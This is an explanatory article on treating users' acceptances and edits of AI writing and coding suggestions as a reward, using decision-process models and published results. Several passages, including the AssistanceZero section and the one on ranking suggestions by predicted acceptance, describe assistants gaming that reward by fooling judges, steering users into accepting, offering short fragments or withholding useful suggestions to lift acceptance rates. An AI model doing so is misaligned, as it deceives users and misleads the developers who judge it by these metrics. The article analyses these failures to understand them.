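# Accepting or editing an assistant's suggestions as a reward signal: decision-process models and how far the signal can be trusted

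## The suggestion loop and the models that describe it

Many AI assistants for writing and programming suggest text, such as the rest of a sentence, a line of code or a whole draft email, that takes effect only if the user accepts it. Gmail offers such suggestions by default, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, and users press Tab to accept one. GitHub Copilot suggests code in much the same way.

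Some companies also train their assistants on what users do with suggestions. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April 2026 the company would train on data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out, including "outputs accepted or modified by you". Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses accepted and rejected suggestions for reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries out behaviour and shifts towards whatever earned a higher score. Researchers call this score the reward, and the process that turns user behaviour into a reward is the reward channel. How far the reward can be trusted depends on what an acceptance or an edit means.

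### One turn of the loop

Suppose a programmer using Copilot in the editor VS Code writes a comment and the first line of a function, then pauses. The context is the code around the cursor and in other open files. The suggestion appears as dimmed text at the cursor. According to the VS Code documentation, the programmer can press Tab to accept the suggestion, press Escape to dismiss it, use a separate shortcut to accept only the next word, or keep typing. Whatever the programmer does, the file and cursor position then form the context for the next suggestion.

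A turn is longer when the assistant drafts email. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) models the context x as a short prompt, the existing document and perhaps the user's calendar. The assistant produces a draft y, and the user turns it into y′. If the user changes nothing, y′ = y, which the paper calls an empty edit, so acceptance is the limiting case of editing. The edit cost is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user inserted, deleted or replaced. If each word is one token, changing "Dear Dr Patel" to "Hi Anita" has an edit cost of three, because there are two replacements and one deletion. An empty edit has an edit cost of zero.

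Software often records a user's response to a suggestion only crudely. Google's *Use Smart Compose and Smart Reply* instructs users to reject a suggestion in Google Docs by continuing to type, but a user who never noticed the suggestion would do the same. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding plugin that reports a suggestion as accepted when the user presses Tab, and as not accepted when ten seconds pass without Tab or the user makes some other edit. The plugin can therefore record the same result for a user who read the suggestion and found it wrong as for one who was away from the keyboard.

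### The loop as a decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a decision-maker whose actions change the situation it will act in next. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of an MDP as they apply to an assistant: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores what happened. For an assistant, the transition function has to include the user's reaction. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

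Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, wrote these parts out for a system that finishes words. The state is the text so far plus k candidate completions from a language model, with their probabilities. The assistant has k + 1 actions, since it can show any one candidate or wait. The user then presses Tab or types the next character, and the language model produces new candidates. The reward measures time saved, in units of the time it takes to type one character. For a suggestion of L characters it is:

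- (1 − α)L − β if the user accepts
- −αL − β if the user ignores it
- 0 if the assistant showed nothing

α is the penalty for reading each character, and β is the fixed penalty for moving the eyes. The paper's default values are about 0.08 for α and 0.12 for β, so the reward is about 4.5 for an accepted five-letter completion and about −0.5 for an ignored one.

A policy is the rule by which the assistant picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, here one sentence, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

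r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0 only the immediate response counts, and with γ = 1 a response ten keystrokes away counts as much as the next one. Chitnis and colleagues use a two-word example to show that the choice of γ can change what the assistant should do. Suppose the user has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they", with the reading cost α at 0.4, far above the default, and β still at 0.12. Showing one of the words now has an expected immediate reward of 0.08 and waiting has zero, so the policy for γ = 0 shows a word. But the next letter will reveal which word the user wants, and completing it then gives a reward of 0.48. Guessing now, and completing the word after the next letter if the guess was wrong, gives an expected total of only 0.32, so the policy for γ = 1 waits. At the default reading cost, both policies would guess now.

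A contextual bandit is a simpler model without the transitions. In each round, the assistant sees a context, acts and collects a reward, and its action does not affect the next context. Misra and colleagues model drafting this way, with each context drawn independently from a fixed distribution. That is plausible for separate emails but less so for successive sentences of one email, because an accepted sentence becomes part of the context for the next. The term "bandit" also implies limited feedback. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) defines bandit feedback as observing only the reward of the action taken. An assistant that showed one draft therefore does not observe how the user would have received a different one.

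None of this yet represents what the user wants. The simulated user in the autocomplete model has a target sentence in mind that the assistant never sees. Chitnis and colleagues note that a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden, could describe this situation, but they kept the plain MDP for its simplicity. In a POMDP, the assistant acts on a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state, and updates it after every observation. Suppose an email assistant starts with a 50% probability that a user prefers short drafts and a 50% probability that they prefer chatty ones. If people who like short drafts accept a short one 80% of the time, and people who like chatty drafts accept it 30% of the time, then one acceptance of a short draft raises the probability of "short" from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. The two acceptance rates are the user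 model, and the accuracy of the update depends on them.

The hidden part of the state can include more than the user's goal. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), on AI-assisted programming, models the probability of acceptance as depending on the code, the suggestion and the programmer's latent state. Usage logs contain the code and the suggestion but not the latent state. For example, a programmer working out an algorithm may dismiss a line they would have welcomed a minute earlier.

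### Reward, observation and event

When a user deletes a suggested "Best regards" and types "Thanks", the edit can enter these models in three places. It changes the document, so it is an event in the transition function. The assistant can learn something about the user's taste from it, so it is also an observation. If the developer scores the assistant by how much users edit its suggestions, the edit is also a negative reward.

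All three appear in one set of equations in an example from robotics. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, consider a robot arm that carries a coffee mug too high above a table until a person pushes it down. The push moves the arm, because its force adds to that of the motors. It is also evidence about θ, the hidden weights that the person puts on things like height and keeping the mug upright. The reward includes a penalty, −λ‖u‖², for the person's effort u. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe a "dual role" of human actions, which earn reward and also signal the hidden state. The action that helps most with the immediate task may not be the one that reveals the most about what the person wants.

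Losey and colleagues write that conventional robot controllers treat a person's push as a mere disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its old path, and the person has to push again. A writing assistant that offers "Best regards" after every deletion has the same defect, since it registers the deletion but doesn't use it as evidence of what the user wants.

It is also a mistake to treat a user's response as a direct measurement of a suggestion's quality. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) notes that a user may reject a suggestion because the model could not produce a good one or because the user did not want one. A fixed penalty treats both cases alike, even though the assistant should offer a better suggestion in the first and none in the second. A POMDP can assign a probability to each explanation and update it from the user's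 later behaviour.

The most consequential mistake is to treat evidence about the goal as the goal itself. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways of training an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for chatbots, the assistant learns to produce what human judges approve of. Judges can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, and training then favours whatever fools them. In an assistance game, the user and assistant share a reward that depends on parameters only the user knows. The user's behaviour helps the assistant estimate those parameters but is not itself the reward, so tricking the user into pressing Tab gains the assistant nothing unless the document also gets closer to what the user wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, but add that they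 require an accurate model of how people behave, which is hard to get.

Their test bed, a building game based on Minecraft, illustrates the difference. The assistant builds the walls of a house too high. The player breaks one block, and the assistant infers the intended height and removes the rest. The player's correction scores +1 because it brings the building one step closer to the goal, while the misplaced block had already scored −1. A reward based on edit cost would instead penalise the assistant for the correction. Training on edit cost therefore favours policies that draw fewer corrections, whether or not the walls end up at the right height.

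### Users compared with paid annotators

The usual alternative is to pay annotators to judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Misra and colleagues point out that nobody does this task naturally, so it costs money, and the labels typically need a quality check. Users edit because they need the result, so their edits cost the developer nothing extra. Since the email will go out under the user's own name, Misra and colleagues think it fair to assume that the feedback is of reasonable quality. Feedback from users is also plentiful. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's autocomplete model handles over 400 million requests a day.

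The data omit much of what happens, though. Cursor shows a suggestion only when the model is confident enough, so the data contain no responses to the rest. GitHub's programme excludes business and enterprise customers and anyone who opts out, and these people may well work differently from those who remain. Users also usually see one suggestion and weigh it against the effort of typing something else, whereas an annotator compares two answers.

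No second person routinely checks whether a user was right to accept a suggestion, so the signal's reliability has to depend on users' stake in their own work rather than on the quality control used for paid labels. The same signal can also serve as the evidence that training on it worked. When GitHub reported "meaningful improvements" from training on the interaction data of Microsoft employees, the improvement it specified was a higher acceptance rate.

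### The argument for trusting the response

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on user responses, with a new version as often as every five hours. They argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition gives a better model. For acceptances and edits, that condition depends on four premises.

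1. The user examined the suggestion. VS Code's documentation describes normal use in these terms: the programmer reviews each suggestion and then decides. The idealized user of Chitnis and colleagues accepts a suggestion exactly when it matches the next part of the intended sentence, which presupposes reading every one.

2. The user can judge the suggestion and answers sincerely. The user can tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and the response expresses that judgement and no other purpose, such as steering what the assistant will do later. Misra and colleagues assume something close to this in mathematical form. If the best policy would produce draft B three times as often as draft A, then users who receive A turn it into B three times as often as users who receive B turn it into A.

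3. The assistant cannot change the response except by being more useful. The models do not guarantee this. Kudashkina, Pilarski and Sutton (2020), in *Document-editing Assistants and Model-based Reinforcement Learning as a Path to Conversational AI*, define the assistant's environment as the document together with the user. An assistant can therefore raise its reward by acting on either, and the premise is that only improvements to the work will do it.

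4. The response captures the consequences that matter. A keypress comes early: VS Code's documentation advises programmers to run the relevant tests before relying on a suggestion they have accepted. Misra and colleagues build the premise into their definition of the best policy, which weights each draft by exp(−c/β), where c is the expected edit cost and β sets how sharply the weight falls. The best draft is then, apart from a pull towards the original model's habits, the one that users change least.

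If the first two premises hold, a user's response shows whether they thought the suggestion was good. Under the third, the response remains an accurate sign of that judgement even as the policy is trained to get more favourable responses. Under the fourth, the user's judgement at the moment of the keypress corresponds to the good or harm that follows. If all four hold, the policy with the higher expected reward is the more helpful one.

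## Acceptance as reward: deciding whether to show a suggestion

The simplest way to use acceptances as a reward is to score each suggestion by whether the user accepted it. Cursor does roughly this with Tab, its autocomplete model, which tries to predict the programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. Tab should often show nothing. Jackson and colleagues point out that even a model with perfect knowledge could not predict the next edit when the code so far doesn't determine it, and that a wrong guess is a distraction. The model therefore has to learn from the reward when to make a suggestion as well as what to suggest.

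### The 25% rule

Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jackson and colleagues illustrate how to get this behaviour with three rewards:

- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

Let p be the acceptance probability. Showing the suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. This is positive exactly when p is above 25%, so a policy that maximises the reward shows only suggestions above that threshold. The expected reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection.

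At a threshold of 25%, one acceptance makes up for three rejections. Users' responses don't show whether that ratio is right, so someone at the company has to decide how much a rejected suggestion annoys people compared with how much an accepted one helps them. Unlike this simplified example, Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump to other places in the code and suggest more there.

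An older approach filters the language model's suggestions without changing the model. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the acceptance probability. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* credits a later version of Copilot's filtering with a 6% relative rise in the acceptance rate. Cursor instead wanted the model to stop producing suggestions that users would reject, because the model represents the code in far more detail than 11 features can.

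### Learning from live responses

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The model tries out actions with some randomness, and each update makes the actions that earned a high reward more probable. The method depends on a theorem about how the expected reward J changes with the model's parameters θ:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward that follows. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that action more likely. The update moves them in this direction after a positive reward and in the opposite direction after a negative one. E is the average over many interactions.

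A model with one parameter shows how this finds the threshold. Suppose the assistant shows a certain suggestion with probability 0.5, computed by applying a logistic function to the parameter. An acceptance then raises the parameter by 0.375 times the step size, and a rejection lowers it by 0.125 times the step size. In 100 rounds, the assistant shows the suggestion 50 times. If users accept it 40% of the time, the 20 acceptances and 30 rejections raise the parameter by a total of 3.75 times the step size, and the assistant learns to show the suggestion more often. If users accept it 10% of the time, the parameter falls by the same amount, and the assistant learns to show it less often. The assistant doesn't need an estimate of the acceptance probability to learn this.

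Rounds in which the assistant shows nothing have a reward of zero and contribute nothing to the update. An assistant that has almost stopped offering a certain kind of suggestion will therefore be slow to learn that users would now welcome it.

The theorem also requires on-policy data, meaning that the actions come from the model being updated. If last week's model mostly offered single lines and today's offers whole functions, last week's acceptances are poor evidence of how users will respond today. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users, collects their responses, updates the model and releases it again. Jackson and colleagues report that each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and contrast this with the usual practice of training on a fixed dataset and releasing a new model every few months.

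Cursor announced the resulting model in September 2025. It makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement comes from showing fewer suggestions that users would reject. That helps if rejected suggestions break people's concentration, but Jackson and colleagues give no figures for how fast users worked or how much of the accepted code they kept.

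The open-source group RLinf has tried to reproduce the method. *Online RL for Code Completion Agent* describes how to connect Continue, a VS Code plugin, to a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters and update the model from accept and reject events. Each request yields one suggestion and one user response, which rules out GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. RLinf instead used a form of PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the model.

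RLinf did not have enough users to supply the feedback, however, so its published results rely on a language model that scored each completion from 0 to 10. The average score on 1,000 test samples rose from 4.532 to 6.897, above the 6.545 of a model with 32 billion parameters. Because the same language model scored completions in both training and testing, this is evidence that a small model can learn to get higher scores from an automated judge. It is still unknown whether real acceptances would have produced the same improvement.

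### Reading costs and the value of waiting

The 25% rule applies to each suggestion separately. The autocomplete model of Chitnis and colleagues also accounts for what the assistant might gain by waiting. Its reward is the typing time that an accepted suggestion saves, minus a penalty α for each character read and a fixed penalty β for moving the eyes.

Chitnis and colleagues started from estimates of 521 milliseconds to write a character, 40 to read one and 60 for two eye movements. Dividing by the writing time gives α = 40/521 and β = 60/521, or about 0.115. The writing time is so long because their data came from handwriting that a device decodes from muscle signals, which was their intended application.

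The example of "this" and "they" showed that a high reading cost can make it better to wait for another letter than to guess, and the same holds for longer words. Suppose a user is equally likely to want "understand" or "underwrite" and has typed "under", with α again at 0.4. A right guess earns 5 × 0.6 − 0.115 = 2.885 and a wrong one −5 × 0.4 − 0.115 = −2.115. The average is 0.385, so a myopic assistant (γ = 0) shows a word. Waiting for the sixth letter and then completing the last four earns 4 × 0.6 − 0.115, or about 2.29. A farsighted assistant (γ = 1) can still earn this after a wrong guess, which raises the average for guessing to about 1.53. That is still less than 2.29, so it waits, giving up the saving on one letter to avoid a 50% chance of making the user read five wrong ones.

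This disagreement depends on an unusually high reading cost. With five letters left to complete, the two assistants differ only if α is between about 0.15 and 0.48, and the default of 0.08 is well below that range. Chitnis and colleagues also computed both optimal policies for the 500 words their language model considered most likely. Even at the reading costs where looking ahead mattered most, the policies disagreed in only about 2% of states.

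The experiments with a simulated user gave similar results. This user types text messages or sentences from Reddit without mistakes. The baseline rule shows the top candidate if the language model gives it a probability above 0.3. The best of three reinforcement learning methods was an offline one that learned from a fixed record of past interactions. Its average return was 9.37, against 9.27 for the baseline, a difference well within the margin of error. PPO saved the user the most characters but showed so many wrong suggestions that its return was lower. When Chitnis and colleagues raised α to 0.4, farsighted PPO did beat myopic PPO, by 3.14 to 2.65, but it still scored below the threshold rule. They suspect this was because their PPO policy had no access to the language model's probabilities.

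### What a wrong suggestion costs a real user

Chitnis and colleagues then measured how much suggestions slow typing, which they had only estimated before. Nine people who use computers at work typed 42 sentences on a keyboard, with and without suggestions. This gave 3,968 cases in which someone typed the same key in the same context under both conditions, and the difference in time was the delay caused by the suggestion. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50. Longer suggestions did not cause measurably longer delays, so α should have been zero.

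With these penalties in the reward, the best threshold for the simulated user also fell to zero, meaning that the assistant should always show its top candidate, however improbable. Showing a wrong five-letter completion lowers the reward by 50/521, or about a tenth of a character, while a right one saves almost five characters. Showing a completion therefore raises the expected immediate reward if it has more than a 2% chance of being right. The penalties look small partly because they are divided by 521 milliseconds per character, which is much slower than people type on a keyboard. At 200 milliseconds per character, the break-even point is still only about 5%, far below the 25% in Cursor's illustration.

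Time saved is a poor guide both to when users want suggestions and to when they do not. Chitnis and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Quinn and Zhai, which found that users often prefer having suggestions even when these slow them down, because typing then feels like less work. But users do not like suggestions to be on all the time. Chitnis and colleagues recommend that research on autocomplete stop treating typing speed as the sole goal.

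This result bears on the fourth premise of the argument for trusting the response, that it captures the consequences that matter. The simulated user satisfies the other three by construction, because it examines every suggestion, never misjudges one, and accepts a suggestion only because it matches. The optimal policy was still one that real users would dislike, because the reward left out part of the burden of being interrupted. Collecting more keystrokes would not help, since keystroke times do not measure that part of the burden. Cursor's penalty of 0.25 for a rejection is in effect a guess at it.

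The test was small and artificial, with nine people copying set sentences, and Chitnis and colleagues note that the results may differ when people write freely. The delay could well be longer for someone who is deciding what to say. A longer delay might justify a higher threshold, but it would not show that users care only about time.

### Predicting acceptance from Copilot's records

In programming, the time spent on a suggestion is harder to ignore, because checking several lines of unfamiliar code can take longer than typing them. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues work out what the threshold should be. Let V be the expected time to check the suggestion, τ the time spent waiting for it, E the time to fix it after accepting it, and W the time to write the code by hand. If the programmer rejects the suggestion, they write the code by hand anyway. The expected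 time with the suggestion is then V + τ + pE + (1 − p)W, and without it W. Showing the suggestion saves time only when

p > (V + τ) / (W − E)

Suppose a suggestion appears at once and takes 3 seconds to check, accepted code takes 8 seconds to fix, and writing the code by hand takes 20. The threshold is 3/(20 − 8), or 25%. If the code is subtle and takes 6 seconds to check, the threshold is 50%. The right threshold therefore varies between suggestions, but a fixed reward for acceptance applies the same one to all of them. The formula also includes the time spent fixing accepted code, which happens after the programmer presses Tab and the software records a success.

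Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate these times well enough to use the formula. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variance. They instead used the acceptance probability alone, reasoning that the more likely a programmer is to accept a suggestion, the more likely it is to be worth showing.

Their data covered 168,807 suggestions that Copilot showed to 535 programmers at Microsoft, who accepted about a fifth of them. They used it to train a filter with two stages. The first stage uses the code and the programmer's recent actions, and can rule out a suggestion before Copilot generates it. The second stage also uses the suggestion itself. On past data, a cautious version of the filter would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions shown, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. Copilot would not have needed to generate 12.9% of suggestions.

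A more aggressive version of the filter would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. Although this is almost as accurate, it would have hidden about a fifth of the suggestions programmers accepted, or between four and five of every 100 suggestions. The acceptance rate among the remaining suggestions would have risen from 22.5% to about 38%. Mozannar and colleagues estimate 45.6%, but expect that figure to be too high. They caution that the test was retrospective and that only a study with users could establish whether such a filter makes programmers more productive.

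The records don't include the programmer's latent state, meaning what they were doing when each suggestion appeared. In an earlier study by the same team, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled this state for each suggestion, choosing from 12 options. Adding the labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, found that engagement depends on timing and recommends making suggestions at clear boundaries in the work, such as after a failed build.

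People also differ in how readily they accept suggestions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company and predicted acceptance before the suggestion appeared, with 92.2% accuracy on a balanced dataset. Two of the strongest predictors were the share of suggestions the developer had accepted in the past week and the version of the editor, which stood in for the version of the AI model. Jiang and colleagues propose using the predictions to hide suggestions that developers would reject. Such a filter would tend to show fewer suggestions to people who have rejected a lot, even when the next one is good. It would also show more to people who accept without much checking.

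### Letting acceptance choose the suggestion

A developer who can predict acceptance may want to use the prediction to choose what to suggest as well as when. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with known solutions that are typically seven lines long. For each problem, the candidate suggestions were all the opening stretches of the correct solution, from the first token alone to the complete solution. A model trained on Copilot's records ranked them by predicted probability of acceptance. All the candidates were correct, so the most useful one was the complete solution.

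When the prompt contained only a description of the problem, the length of the top-ranked candidate was more or less random. When it also contained at least one line of code, the model tended to rank fragments highest. The top-ranked candidate came from the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 of the problems, and was a single token for at least 40.

Mozannar and colleagues had expected this, because a programmer is more likely to agree with the first line of a suggestion than with all of it. If each of seven lines has a 90% chance of suiting the programmer, independently of the others, the whole suggestion suits them only 48% of the time. The first line alone is more likely to be accepted, but it supplies 0.9 useful lines on average, against more than three for the whole suggestion. The researchers add that the model was trained only on suggestions Copilot had shown, which may explain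 part of the bias toward short ones.

GitHub met the same problem with Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It began to optimise also for accepted and retained characters, which counts only the text that users accept and do not later delete. An early version trained with reinforcement learning produced completions that were too long and full of comments, so GitHub added penalties for unnecessary commentary.

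### Acceptance rate as a product metric

Companies still report the acceptance rate when they release a new model, often together with a fall in the number of suggestions. GitHub has published both figures for three releases of Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose edits near the cursor as well as completions. The last column of the table gives an estimate of the change in accepted suggestions, calculated by multiplying the changes in those two figures. This assumes that the acceptance rate is a share of suggestions shown.

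| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Users accepted substantially more suggestions than before only with the April release. With the other releases, the acceptance rate rose because the assistant showed fewer suggestions. Users may have wanted this, since GitHub made the May release in response to complaints about too many suggestions, and users hid suggestions less often after each release. But the acceptance rate would have risen in the same way if the assistant had withheld useful suggestions along with the bad ones.

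JetBrains, which makes programming editors, has some evidence of that loss. *Mellum* (2025), a paper on its completion model, gives the acceptance rate and the ratio of completed code as the main quality metrics. The ratio is the share of all code in the editor that completion wrote. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) tested a filter trained on users' acceptances and rejections. In live experiments with three programming languages, the filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, but the ratio of completed code fell by 10% to 14%. The groups had between 62 and 151 users each, and the falls were not statistically significant, but the ratio fell for all three languages, as offline tests had predicted.

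De Moor and colleagues also describe two ways a filter changes the data it learns from. While the filter is running, the company records responses only to the suggestions it let through, so the company has to switch it off to collect fair training data for the next filter. Users also adapt to the filter. When a second model blocked about 20% of requests before the assistant generated anything, the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%, because people changed how they worked and created more occasions for suggestions. A contextual bandit does not account for this change in behavior.

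Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* argues that an acceptance rate can be too high, since a developer can raise it by having the model make only one suggestion an hour. Cognition therefore kept the frequency of predictions constant and tried to increase the amount of code that users accept. It reports 54% more characters per prediction at an unchanged acceptance rate. In interviews, some users said the model was too aggressive and others said it was not bold enough, so Cognition added a setting for aggressiveness. The two groups would need different thresholds for showing a suggestion, and a reward averaged over both would suit neither.

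Counting accepted characters still does not measure what happens to them afterwards. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) followed 53,600 cases after acceptance and found that developers mostly either keep the code nearly intact or remove it. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026), programmers kept 13.7% of 452 accepted autocomplete suggestions intact in the finished program and discarded 62.2%. Writers in the same study kept 92.8% of AI-inserted characters. One possible reason is that faulty code fails when someone runs it, while prose has no comparable test. The two groups also differed in their tasks and in the length of the suggestions, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. For code, at least, a reward given when the programmer presses Tab counts many suggestions as successes that the programmer soon discards.

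According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's newest model for Copilot gets a reward of 0 or 1 from a language model grader and automatic checks, such as whether the code still compiles, rather than from whether the user accepts the suggestion. To refine the grader, the developers compared its verdicts with users' recorded responses, had an AI agent revise the grading instructions, and repeated this for 24 rounds until the error rates stopped changing much. The grader can score suggestions that no user has seen, so the developers don't have to deploy every version, but its standards still come partly from what users accepted and dismissed.

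The same team found that the interface affects users' responses even with the same model. When they stopped showing ignored suggestions again in another form, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. With a reward based on dismissals, this drop would have counted as an improvement in the model.

Another way to avoid the problem is to leave the user's response out of the reward. *NES* (2025), a system separate from Copilot's feature, compares the model's prediction with the edit the developer made next. An exact match gets the highest reward, a similar edit gets partial credit, and anything else gets −1. The assistant cannot raise this reward by showing less or by offering fragments, but it loses reward for proposing a better edit than the one the developer made.

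## Acceptance as evidence about a hidden goal

An assistant can also treat an acceptance as evidence about the user's goal, which it cannot see, rather than as the reward. The reward then depends on that goal. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveys assistants that offer help unasked and describes a model of this kind. Its reward is the benefit to the task, plus any long-term benefit the user would endorse, minus penalties for interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy. Acceptances, rejections and ignored suggestions affect only the assistant's beliefs.

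An assistant gets responses only to the suggestions it makes. Tang and colleagues warn that rewarding acceptances therefore favours moments when people readily say yes, and may neglect people who would have benefited from suggestions at other times.

### Hidden-goal decision processes

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, gave the idea a precise form called the hidden-goal MDP. It has these parts:

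- a set of world states S, which the assistant can see
- a finite set of goals G, from which the user picks one at the start of each episode
- actions for the user and the assistant, who take turns (the assistant can also do nothing)
- a transition function T and a reward function R, both of which may depend on the goal
- the user's policy π(a | s, g), which is the probability that a user with goal g takes action a in state s
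- starting probabilities for the states and goals

This is a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden, and the goal stays fixed throughout the episode. When the user takes action a in state s, the assistant multiplies the probability of each goal g by π(a | s, g) and rescales the results to sum to one. The policy π is the user model, and the user need not behave optimally.

Finding the best assistant policy is hard. Fern and colleagues prove that even deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known algorithm solves them quickly in general. Removing all chance from the environment makes ordinary POMDPs easier but does not help here, because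 the user's behaviour can still be random.

The proof turns a logical formula into a game. The user secretly picks one clause of the formula as the goal. The user and the assistant then take turns setting variables to true or false, with the user choosing at random. The assistant scores 1 if the secret clause ends up true. To be certain of scoring, it needs a strategy that makes every clause true whatever the user does, and deciding whether such a strategy exists is known to be PSPACE-complete. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological because the user's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

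They therefore define a more restricted model, the helper-action MDP, which closely resembles autocomplete. For each action the user could take, the assistant has a matching helper action, such as offering the word the user might type next. If the action suits the goal, the user accepts it and the assistant earns 1. Otherwise the user does something else and the assistant earns 0. They assume that users can manage without help, that users always notice and accept good help, and that bad help does no harm. Under these assumptions the total reward is the number of acceptances, and maximising it can differ from serving the hidden goal only if an assumption fails.

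Computing the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random, but a simple myopic rule comes close. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the user has done and suggests the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their starting probabilities. Each rejection eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose a user has one of eight equally likely sentences in mind and the assistant keeps suggesting the next word. After three rejections at most one sentence is left, so the assistant makes no further mistakes.

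In general, the expected number of rejections is at most the entropy of the starting probabilities. Entropy measures uncertainty and equals log₂ n for n equally likely goals. With 1,000 such goals, the user declines at most nine suggestions. Fern and colleagues also construct cases in which every policy averages at least (log₂ n)/2 rejections, so no other rule could do much better in the worst case.

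Starting with the wrong probabilities for the goals does limited damage, because the bound rises only by a measure of how far those probabilities are from the true ones. A wrong assumption about how users respond can do more damage, because the rule permanently drops every goal that a declined suggestion would have suited. If a tired user declines one good suggestion, the rule can eliminate the true goal.

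Fern and colleagues tested less rigid versions, which weigh goals by probability, on 12 computer science graduate students. In one game, the student crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch something, and the assistant tried to open the right door in advance. With the better version, students took 55% fewer actions than the minimum they would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In a cooking game with eight recipes, the better version saved 64%.

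The assistants modelled people as close to rational, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(K·Q), where Q is how well the user can do after that action and K sets how reliably users pick the best one. This suited the door game, in which the computer told each student what to fetch and the routes were easy to see. Some students always took a favourite path whatever the assistant did, but the assistant still saved about half the actions even when they took a longer route than necessary.

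A test on 810 recorded requests to open or save files compared Fern and colleagues' assistant with an existing program that suggested three folders once per request. The assistant revised its three suggestions after every click, treating the user's decision to look elsewhere as evidence about which folder they wanted. When it considered all 226 folders, this reduced the average number of clicks from 1.32 to 1.23. The simulated user accepted any shortcut that helped, so the test could not show how well the method works with people who overlook helpful shortcuts.

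### How much one acceptance is worth

The value of an acceptance as evidence depends on how often the user would have accepted anyway. Suppose an email assistant considers it equally likely that a user wants a formal or an informal reply, and it shows a formal draft. An attentive user accepts a draft in the right style with probability 0.9 and one in the wrong style with probability 0.1. If the user accepts, the probability that they want a formal reply becomes

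0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

Now suppose half of all users accept everything. The chance of acceptance is then 0.95 for a draft in the right style (the average of 0.9 and 1) and 0.55 for one in the wrong style. One acceptance raises the belief only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55), or about 0.63. A rejection still lowers it to 0.10, because only attentive users reject anything.

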